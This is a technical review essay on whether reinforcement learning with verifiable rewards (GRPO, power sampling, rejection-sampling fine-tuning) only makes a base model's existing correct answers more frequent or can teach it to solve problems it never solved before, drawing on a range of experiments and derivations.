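Training that rewards only correct answers can still make a model unable to solve a problem, because GRPO updates the model using only the answers it samples. This couldn't happen with unlimited sampling, because rewarding correct answers would then raise their total probability, however low it was at the start. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, each training problem came up about 29 times with eight answers each, or about 232 answers in all. If the model's success rate on a problem had stayed at 0.002 throughout, there would have been a 63% chance that none of those answers was correct.

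A group of answers to one problem that all fail doesn't change the model by itself, but updates from the other problems in the batch tend to make the model's usual approaches more likely. If those approaches fail on that problem, the rare correct one can become even rarer before GRPO ever samples it. Each drop in the success rate makes another all-failed group more likely.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the result "pass@k inversion": the trained model does better with one attempt and worse with many. Zhou sorts prompts into four classes by the base model's success rate p:

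| Class | Success rate of the base model | What training should do |
|---|---|---|
| Solved-easy | above 0.6 | make the usual, correct answer more frequent |
| Reachable | 0.1 to 0.6 | find enough correct answers to reinforce |
| Boundary | about 0.002 to 0.1 | risk losing the rare correct answers |
| Out of reach | below about 0.002 | have little to lose |

A prompt belongs to the boundary class only if 256 attempts have at least a 40% chance of producing a correct answer. On this account, losses should be concentrated in this class. To prevent these losses, Zhou samples eight answers to each prompt from the base model and, if none is correct, replaces GRPO's usual update on that prompt with a penalty for drifting from the base model.

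In three training runs on Qwen2.5-7B, Zhou reports that ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary prompts by an average of 39 points, and that the penalty removed the loss. These figures need confirmation. Zhou's tables give an average of 201 prompts that the base model solved and the GRPO model lost, but 654 for the boundary prompts alone, which should be no more than the total. The pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also exactly match Yue and colleagues' on two benchmarks, although Zhou describes a run of 1,000 steps and theirs lasted 150. The sampling arithmetic makes the explanation plausible, and Yue and colleagues' table shows the overall decline, but it is still uncertain how much of that decline falls on boundary prompts.

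### Getting the gains without training

If training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, then drawing answers from the untrained model in a different way might achieve something similar. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this at Harvard. Let p(x) be the probability that the base model writes the complete answer x. They draw answers from the *power distribution*:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

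Setting α = 1 gives the original model. The experiments used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it works one token at a time. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer, while another has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three answers of 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the first opening, which leads to the most likely complete answer, becomes the more likely one. The equivalent low temperature gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the second opening remains more likely.

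There are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The model writes 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the rewrite or the old version, using a random rule that favours more likely text. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next 192 tokens. The method needs no checker or training, but on MATH500 it generates almost nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once.

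They compared it with GRPO training on MATH:

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| with low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| with power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| after GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| with low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
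| with power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| after GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovers about 86% of GRPO's gain for both models. A low temperature alone, which needs no extra computation, recovers 67% for the mathematics model and 54% for the general one. So a good part of what looks like learned reasoning when GRPO is compared with a base model at its ordinary temperature can be obtained by changing a sampling setting. Power sampling also kept the base model's pass@k at large k on MATH500, while GRPO's levelled off. Karan and Du report an even larger advantage for power sampling on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO was a weak baseline there because it had barely raised the MATH500 score and had lowered the HumanEval score.

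Later work supports the result but raises doubts about the explanation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the gains and introduced an approximation that cut the time per prompt from 4.1 minutes to 0.36. Power sampling added less to a model already trained with GRPO, as one would expect if GRPO had already had much of the same effect. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a model trained towards the power distribution without any rewards. With a single answer, it achieved 94% of the MATH500 gain that the sampler got from 16 candidates. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, also trained models to match the distribution, more closely than samplers do, but the gains varied with the model and task. They suspect that the samplers work simply because they pick text the base model finds likely. This matters little for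 the question of where RLVR's gains come from, since the answers come from the base model either way.

Similar scores don't prove that GRPO and power sampling do the same thing, however. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how they are related. If reinforcement learning maximises reward r(x) minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from the base model, the best possible result is

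$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Setting the reward to log p(x), the model's own confidence in its answer, gives p(x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1/3, this is the distribution Karan and Du used. (The "self-distillation" in the title means training a model on its own power-sampled answers. It resembles RFT, but without a checker to remove the wrong ones.)

Power sampling therefore favors answers the model already gives with high probability, whereas RLVR favors correct ones. When the model is confidently wrong, power sampling makes the wrong answer more likely and RLVR makes it less likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer half the time and the right one 30% of the time, with the rest spread thinly over many others. At α = 4 the right answer's share falls to about 11%, whereas GRPO would have plenty of correct samples to reinforce. GRPO's gain would still be redistribution,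 since the base model already gives the right answer, but likelihood alone could not have produced it. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' RFT run started from the same base model's answers as RLVR but had a very different result, barely improving accuracy.

### What a thousand failures can show

A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The same uncertainty applies to the trained model, which may still solve the four AIME problems it seemed to lose, but less often. No number of failures brings the bound down to zero, so the claim that training can't go beyond the base model can't be refuted unless it specifies the success rate below which a problem counts as unsolvable.

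Yue and colleagues answer that the size of the probability is what matters. Reinforcement learning with millions of samples might find a solution that the base model produces once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but almost certainly not one it produces once in ten billion. In their experiments, the base model solved most of the problems within 128 or 1,024 attempts. So their claim is that training builds on solutions a researcher could also have found by sampling, and it would be wrong if trained models regularly solved problems that the base model had failed to solve in many thousands of attempts.

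A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is still of little use to most people, who would have to pay for an average of 1,000 answers and then recognise the right one. A programmer with good tests can recognise it, but a student with a mathematics problem usually can't, and taking the most common answer would select a wrong one. Yue and colleagues accept this. They use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, not to measure its usefulness, and they value RLVR because it makes good answers come up sooner.

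Yue and colleagues have also made their claim more modest. In their 2025 paper, they described all the trained models' reasoning paths as already present in the base model. In their NeurIPS talk, they said current gains "mainly come from improved sampling efficiency, and rarely expand reasoning boundary". By then they had also tested a stronger model, Mistral's Magistral Medium, and found the same result. On their website, they say they don't rule out a different outcome with larger models and more training data.

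This view fits problems with many steps less well. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It would solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model would solve the problem 60% of the time. With twenty steps, the base model would succeed about once in a million attempts and the trained model 36% of the time. Every step was already in the base model's answers, as Yang found for physics, yet solving the twenty-step problem would count as a capability gain at any k researchers normally use. However, GRPO would almost never sample a correct answer to that problem at the start, so the model would first have to become reliable at the steps by training on shorter problems.

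## The view that training can teach problems a model never solved

Yue and colleagues tested models mostly on mathematics and programming, which base models have already seen a lot of. Researchers who think RLVR can do more than redistribute probability among solutions the base model can already produce have often invented their own problems, so that the base model has no similar solutions to draw on and fails every attempt. Solving such a problem after training is a capability gain, not "self-distillation" as Nath and colleagues use the term.

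### A programming language no model had seen

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model from no successes in 128 attempts per problem to a perfect score. Their benchmark, DELTA, groups synthetic programming problems into families that each rely on a common method. This experiment used a family from Manufactoria, a set of puzzles based on a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers replaced the game's drawings with a small text language, whose rules are explained in the prompt. One kind of instruction removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot by that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. No model can have memorised the solutions, because the researchers invented the language and the puzzles.

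In the HAS family of problems, the factory must accept a robot if a given run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red, appears anywhere on its tape. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, failed all 12,800 attempts at the 100 test problems, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000 with 95% confidence. One of its failed programs compares the tape with the pattern colour by colour and rejects the robot at the first mismatch, so it can find the pattern only at the start of the tape. A correct program has to keep track of how much of the pattern it has just seen and, after a mismatch, continue from the right place.

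Ordinary GRPO with a reward only for programs that passed every test case made no progress, because groups in which every program failed gave the model nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues then tried partial credit, with the reward equal to the share of test cases a program passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. One likely reason is that a wrong program can pass many tests. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which the tape lacks the pattern.

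Sun and colleagues succeeded by using partial credit as a warm-up and then switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test. Then the rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole test set. They call this jump *grokking*, a word researchers first used for neural networks that suddenly generalise long after memorising their training examples.

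The model probably wrote some correct programs during the 450-step wait. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 answers each, or 768 programs. Even if only one in 1,000 was fully correct, the model would have produced about 350 correct programs in that time. The same method, with different colours, solves all HAS problems, so a success on one could help with the others.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the wait. In one version, when a problem came up again, they added as many as three of the model's earlier correct programs to the new group. The jump came sooner, but the model then improved more slowly, probably because the old programs no longer matched what it would write. In another version, they also showed the model the tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. The jump again came sooner, but training became less stable.

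A sequence of easier families could replace the warm-up if it included the right intermediate family. The model first trained on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. It almost completely mastered HAS after practising matching patterns, such as repeated blocks of colours, but its pass rate was low after practising reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them with a threshold.

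The same delay followed by a jump occurred when the researchers trained a 14B model, Nemotron, on HAS. But the warm-up failed on a harder family of problems, in which the program must put colours at the front of the tape although the language can only add them at the end. Partial credit rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test. DELTA is strong evidence that a large capability gain is possible, at least at k = 128.

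### What carried over to new problems

For the transfer tests, Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA, in which the model writes a program to predict where objects bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. They trained the same 4B model on 6,000 basic problems covering six kinds of scene, such as a rotating container, a moving container or several balls at once. The pass rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. They then tested the model in three ways:

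| Transfer test | What was new | Programs passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Harder versions of the training scenes | 50–75% on easy, 15–50% on medium, under 10% on hard |
| Compositional | Two features that the model had practised separately | 60–70% |
| Transformative | Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat | Near zero |

The trained model scored 70–85% on new problems at the basic level. Its score on the combined scenes was a large gain, because it had scored near zero on them before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining features is easier in code than in mathematics, because a program can join two pieces of simulation code without any new idea. The failure on repeating motion is harder to interpret. A fully correct simulator would handle that too, so the model's programs may have been good enough for ordinary scenes but not correct in general.

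These tests don't show how far a skill transfers when the model starts with no successes. The base model already solved some of the basic bouncing problems, so the researchers could use the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

### Longer training and longer mazes

A researcher who stopped the Manufactoria run 400 steps after the warm-up would have recorded a failure. Nvidia's May 2025 ProRL study makes a broader case for long training. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration began. The team reported new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

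Sun and colleagues cite ProRL's gains on two-dimensional letter puzzles, which its base model did poorly on. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy. Some of the gains may also come from finishing more answers within the token limit. That explained almost all of the improvement when Yang tested the later ProRL v2 on physics, though Yang did not test puzzles.

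A study of mazes gave the base model far more attempts than DELTA did. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, to solve pictures of mazes by writing the exact sequence of moves (up, down, left or right) from start to goal. They presented the work in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing.

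They trained the model with GRPO on 4,700 mazes with routes of one to five steps. As in DELTA's warm-up, the reward included partial credit, here for the number of correct moves before the first mistake. The results by route length were:

| Steps in the route | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 1,024 attempts | Trained model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 69% | 61.1% | 100% |
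| 4 | 0.2% | 17% | 29.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 41% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 8 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model was trained on mazes of up to five steps. After training, it solved both five-step mazes and longer ones of six and seven steps that the base model had failed in every attempt, so these are capability gains even at k = 1,024.

The base model's score of zero is worse than chance. A program that chose five moves at random would find a five-step route once in 1,024 attempts on average, which gives it a 63% chance of at least one success in that many attempts. Something in the base model's answers must therefore have been systematically wrong, and training may have corrected that as well as adding a skill. For six-step mazes, random moves would succeed within 1,024 attempts 22% of the time, about half as often as the trained model.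 In a single attempt, though, the trained model was about 20 times as likely to succeed as random moves.

Shen and colleagues also tested the trained model on real maps without further training. It planned shorter routes than the base model in all nine kinds of setting, including zoos, trails and campuses. On long questions about transit maps, accuracy rose only from 6.0% to 7.5%.

### Counting an answer only if its reasoning is sound

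Wen and colleagues, at Microsoft Research Asia and several universities, argue that ordinary pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability, because with many attempts the models can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct answer.

They therefore propose CoT-pass@k, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, but counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also correct. If 10 of a model's 1,024 answers to a problem are correct, but all 10 have faulty reasoning, its pass@1024 on that problem is 100% and its CoT-pass@1024 is zero.

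Reading so many solutions by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used an 8B model from DeepSeek to judge them. The model checked each solution several times, and the researchers reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most, or all of the checks to approve the reasoning. They also read some of the model's verdicts on the hardest problems.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version that ByteDance and Tsinghua had trained using DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to k = 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the difference was small because the base model also soon found sound solutions. On Minerva, which includes many physics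 problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

A lead at k = 1,024 means the trained model found sound solutions to some problems for which the base model found none. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a lead of ten percentage points would come from just three problems. Yue and colleagues had also checked reasoning by hand and found a sound derivation for most of the hardest AIME problems that their base model solved. Strict judging may partly explain the disagreement, because Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps can lose credit for a correct idea.

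They also prove that rewarding final answers can improve reasoning that the checker never looks at. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and q the share of answers with sound reasoning. In a large group with standard deviation σ, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{faulty: } \frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

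With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and q = 0.1, an answer with sound reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.4, and one with faulty reasoning gets about −0.16. So GRPO favours sound reasoning whenever it leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. However, the proof assumes that σ is above zero, which excludes groups in which every answer is wrong. The proof therefore explains how a model's reasoning can improve on problems it sometimes solves, but not how the model first solves one.

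Their own training run tests that question more directly. Following the DAPO recipe, they sampled 64 answers from the base model for each of 17,000 training problems and identified the problems on which all 64 failed. During training, the model began to solve these problems too, though more slowly than the others. But 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, so the base model may have been able to solve many of them with more attempts.

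### How many successes a run needs

A problem can look impossible in a test and still be learnable. If a model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,024 attempts will all fail, so most researchers would classify it as unsolved. But training may involve many more attempts. If each group has N answers, the expected number of groups with at least one success is the number of groups multiplied by the model's pass@N on such problems. Training on 10,000 groups of 16 answers to problems this hard would therefore give about 16 groups containing a success. At a success rate of 1 in a million, the expected number would be 0.16, and about 85% of such runs would produce no successes.

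In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether 16 successful groups are enough. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million simple text games, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. In one game, a locked chest blocks the player's exit, with a key and a hammer beside it. Normally the key works on 80% of tries and the hammer never works. But in 5% of cases the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. A failed key looks the same in both cases, but after two failures the chance that the lock has changed is 57%, so the player should switch to the hammer.

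The researchers varied the share of decisions after two failures that showed this switch in the example games, from one in 23 to one in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO. They used each model's success rates before training to calculate how many groups should contain at least one attempt that switched tools and won. Across 400 runs, a run had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected total was about 35 such groups. About one run in ten learned it with 10 expected groups, and about nine in ten did with 80.

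The number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of successful attempts. In one comparison, every run had 102,400 attempts. With groups of 4, nine out of ten runs learned to switch, but with groups of 256 only one did, because a second success in the same group adds little. Repeating problems helped, since each repeat gives the model a new group. Showing 400 problems eight times each instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all ten.

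Runs with too few successes reduced the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. Zhou describes the same kind of loss. At one level of rarity, no run learned the switch on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times the budget. A researcher with only the normal budget would have concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't teach it.

In most runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Its successes on other obstacles had taught it a general rule to try the other tool after repeated failure.

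The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles. The models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, far fewer than any model in common use, and the games used a vocabulary of 108 tokens. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed. The researchers could not train OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model, on the game because it made too many invalid moves.

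As a rough guide, a run that needs 35 successful groups would have to sample about 22,000 groups of 16 attempts at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, and 2.2 million groups at a rate of 1 in a million. DELTA used 48 groups per step and took about three days for 1,000 steps on 16 high-end processors, so at that speed 2.2 million groups would take more than four months. The problems in those groups would also have to share a method, because successes on unrelated problems would not add up in the same way.

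### Problems just past what the model can do

If training depends on the model sometimes solving the training problems, their difficulty should decide whether it produces capability gains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this on models whose whole training history they controlled. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on generated word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

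On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the range of problems used for training. On longer problems, the results depended on the training range. GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, even though this run did not include them and the base model had scored near zero on them. Zhang and colleagues call the most useful training range the model's *edge of competence*. Training on problems well below or well above it mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

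This pattern arises partly because the base model already solved nearly all the problems with 2 to 10 operations within 128 attempts, which left pass@128 little room to rise. The base model could also solve some of the problems with 11 to 14 operations, so some of the gains there must come from training that made existing solutions more likely. The gains at 15 to 20 operations are better evidence of new capability.

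Earlier training also limited what GRPO could add. When the researchers moved the problems to a new story setting, GRPO failed if simple examples of that setting had made up 0.1% or less of pre-training, and succeeded once they made up 1%. They also tried mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which the model learns to predict the text of worked problems at the edge of its competence. With the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by GRPO scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than GRPO alone.

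Zhang and colleagues think this explains why other studies disagree. In their view, Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and code that pre-training had already covered well, which left little room for gains. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Yue and colleagues' own run the base model failed about a third of the training problems in all 256 attempts, yet pass@256 on the training set still fell. The model had room to improve, but perhaps too few problems were at the right distance from what it could already solve.

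### How solvable problems can lead to unsolved ones

A model's edge of competence moves as it learns. Training on problems it can sometimes solve may raise its success rate on harder ones until a correct answer to one of those turns up in a group, and GRPO can then reinforce that answer directly. Take again a problem with several independent steps, now with a stage partway through training at which the model gets each step right 80% of the time:

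| Chance of getting each step right | 5-step problem | 10-step problem | 20-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

At first, GRPO's groups of 16 attempts would almost never contain a success on the 20-step problem, but 40% of groups on the 5-step problem would contain at least one. If practice on short problems raised the model's chance of getting each step right to 80%, 17% of groups on the 20-step problem would contain a success, and the model could start learning from that problem too.

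Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) observed something similar in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of connections describing a network with ten branches, each ten points long, and asked for the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The model never found it, and reinforcement learning did not help. Three methods that other researchers had designed for rare rewards also failed. Two of them scored individual steps, and the third encouraged more varied answers.

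They then replaced half the training problems with smaller networks, with five branches of five points, which the model could sometimes solve. With the same algorithm, it learned to solve the large networks too. In a separate run, a model trained only on the small networks solved about 65% of the large ones, although it had never received a reward for one. This explains how the mixed training worked, because once the model could solve some large networks, groups in which every attempt failed would no longer have been an obstacle.

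Other easy problems didn't help. When the small networks had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess, which doesn't work when there are ten. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer directly, without backtracking. In both cases, it mastered the easy half of the training set and solved none of the hard half. DELTA's two intermediate families led to a similar split, which suggests that easier problems help only if they require the same method as the harder ones.

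Progress also depends on the gaps between levels of difficulty. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified transformer that can already carry out each step and has to learn to chain steps. They proved that when only final answers are rewarded, training on long problems alone gives the model almost no signal. When training mixes problems of different lengths and the gaps between lengths are small, the model progresses smoothly from each length to the next. If the gaps are large, it stops improving for a long time and then improves suddenly, much as DELTA's model did. In their experiments on multiplying long numbers, large gaps in the number of digits sometimes stopped progress altogether.

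A training program can also choose problems by checking which ones the model currently gets wrong. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, calculated how much this could save in theory. Let C measure how rarely the starting model produces correct solutions, d the complexity of the family of models, and ε the error rate the researchers want to reach. Leaving out logarithmic factors, choosing problems in this way reduces the number of answers the model must generate from

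$$\frac{dC}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{to}\quad dC + \frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

With C = 1,000 and a target error of 1%, that is a drop from 100,000d to 1,100d. A weak starting model then adds a one-off amount of training at the beginning instead of multiplying the training needed for the whole run. But that initial amount still grows with C, so a model that almost never succeeds would take a very long time to get started.

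Comparing only the starting and final models cannot reveal such a chain. In the table's example, the final model's success on the 20-step problem would count as a capability gain over the starting model. But partway through training, the model already solved the problem 1.2% of the time, which gave it a 95% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. Measured from that point, the rest of the improvement would almost certainly count as redistribution. GRPO would have reinforced only answers the model had just produced, and the model would still have learned to solve a problem that was out of reach at the start. To detect this, researchers would have to save the model at intervals and estimate its success rate on each problem every time. Nath and colleagues tested their models every 16 steps, but they classified the gains using only the answers sampled before training.

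## Whether training on a model's own correct answers works as well

If RLVR mostly makes a model's occasional correct answers more frequent, then collecting those answers and training the model to imitate them should be a simpler way to get the same result. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues' STaR had a model write one solution to each problem, retrained the original model on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues sampled many answers per problem and called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). ReST and ReST-EM repeated the sampling and training over several rounds.

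RFT is "self-distillation" in Kim and colleagues' sense, a way of training and not a count of outcomes.

### Why imitation should match reinforcement learning

The expectation has a mathematical basis. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward on a problem is then the success rate p, which is the sum of the probabilities π(y) of all the correct answers y. The basic form of reinforcement learning for language models, the policy gradient, changes the parameters in the direction that raises p fastest. That direction is the gradient ∇p:

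$$\nabla p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \nabla \pi(y) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

The second step uses the rule from calculus that ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. Multiplying and dividing by p gives

$$\nabla p = p \times \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

The fraction π(y)/p is the probability of getting the correct answer y when sampling from the model and discarding wrong answers. If the only two correct answers have probabilities of 3% and 1%, the first makes up three quarters of what remains. The gradient ∇log π(y) is the step a model takes when it trains to imitate y. The policy gradient therefore equals the success rate p times the average imitation step on correct answers the model currently gives. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this identity in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and use it to compare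 several algorithms.

Wrong answers no longer appear in the formula. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so lowering the probability of every wrong answer has, on average, the same effect as raising the probability of the correct ones. Davis and Recht add that a flexible enough model would end up with all its probability on correct answers under any of these algorithms.

### Where the two methods part

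The identity holds only for answers from the model in its current state. After the first update, basic RFT keeps training on the starting model's answers, often for several passes. If the model learned to imitate them perfectly, it would reproduce the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions, including lucky guesses. GRPO keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes. A method that works on many problems earns more reward than a guess that worked once, so it can become more common in the next batch and earn more reward again.

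Wrong answers also cancel out only on average, and a real group may have only eight answers. Suppose a problem has two valid methods but the group contains only one. Imitating that method tends to take probability from everything else, including the other valid method, whereas training against the wrong answers tends to free probability for both.

The methods also weight problems differently. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon University and three other institutions, lists the weights that several algorithms give to ∇p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts GRPO's at 1/√(p(1 − p)) for large groups. Multiplying by p turns this into a weight on the imitation step:

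| Success rate p | Plain policy gradient: p | GRPO: √(p/(1 − p)) | Imitating a fixed number of correct answers: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 3 | 1 |

RFT with a fixed number of correct answers per problem therefore puts more weight on hard problems than GRPO does, as long as it can find enough correct answers to them. If RFT instead keeps every correct answer, it collects 90 times as many for a problem with a 90% success rate as for one with a 1% success rate, so it starts out with the same weights as the plain policy gradient.

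The equal weights in the last column have a link to pass@k. Their update follows the gradient of log p, and

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

The plain policy gradient keeps only the first term, pass@1. In theory, imitation should therefore preserve rare solutions better than plain reinforcement learning does.

### What happened when a model imitated itself

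Kim and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The version after reinforcement learning was a public model that other researchers had trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, on the harder problems in the MATH training set. Kim and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question from each model and grouped the questions by how many of the base model's answers were correct.

On the training questions, reinforcement learning helped most with those of moderate difficulty for the base model. The average success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on questions the base model had solved in 65 to 128 of its attempts, and by 24.7 points on those it had solved in 17 to 64. It rose by only 0.6 points on questions with 1 to 4 successes and by 0.5 on those with none. On the 500 test questions, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts was 97.2% before training and 97.0% after, so by that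 measure training made the model more likely to answer correctly on questions it could already solve, but did not increase the number it could solve.

Kim and colleagues also write that training sacrifices the hardest questions. Of the 18 test questions with 1 to 4 successes before training, three had none afterwards. This is weak evidence, because a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of producing no correct answer in the next 256 attempts. If the 18 questions were spread evenly over one, two, three and four successes, two or three would drop to zero by chance alone.

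For the RFT run, they took up to eight of the base model's correct answers to each of the 7,500 training questions and trained the base model to imitate them. They then repeated the procedure with correct answers from the model that had been through reinforcement learning, and did the same with a general-purpose 3B model that they had trained with GRPO themselves:

| Model | 1.5B, training questions | 1.5B, test questions | 3B, training questions | 3B, test questions |
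|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0% | 62.6% | 59.3% | 54.9% |
| Base model after imitating itself | 74.7% | 63.4% | 73.6% | 58.7% |
| RL model | 80.9% | 74.8% | 67.9% | 63.6% |
| RL model after imitating itself | 84.4% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 64.4% |
| Base model after imitating the RL model | 80.5% | 74.2% | 73.6% | 64.5% |

After training on its own correct answers, the 1.5B model could answer its training questions but improved very little on others. The 3B model gained 3.8 points on the test, compared with 8.7 from GRPO, so the shortfall varies a good deal between models.

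The last row is the most informative because only the training answers differ. The student is the same base model, still trained by imitation with no reward and no wrong answers, yet it nearly matches or slightly exceeds the RL model on the test. Imitation can therefore produce the whole gain if the answers are suitable, so the weak point was the base model's own correct answers. The 3B student scored 73.6% on the training questions with either teacher, but 5.8 points higher on the test when the correct answers came from the RL model.

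Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that reinforcement learning produced good answers that were absent from the base model's output before training. The base model may also write answers of this kind, mixed in with guesses and muddled solutions that happen to end correctly. Yue and colleagues' perplexity test supports this possibility, since the trained model's answers had low perplexity under their base model. Kim and colleagues also found no obvious mark of quality in the RL model's answers, which were about as long as the base model's and had fewer phrases such as "wait" or "let's check".

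In the 1.5B comparison, the researchers also prompted the RL model to reason step by step and box its answer, but gave the base model only the question. Some of the 1.5B student's gain may therefore come from learning that format. They don't report such a difference for the 3B model, so its smaller gap is probably the safer estimate. *RLVR vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues), the version of the study presented at NeurIPS, no longer mentions the self-imitation result in its abstract.

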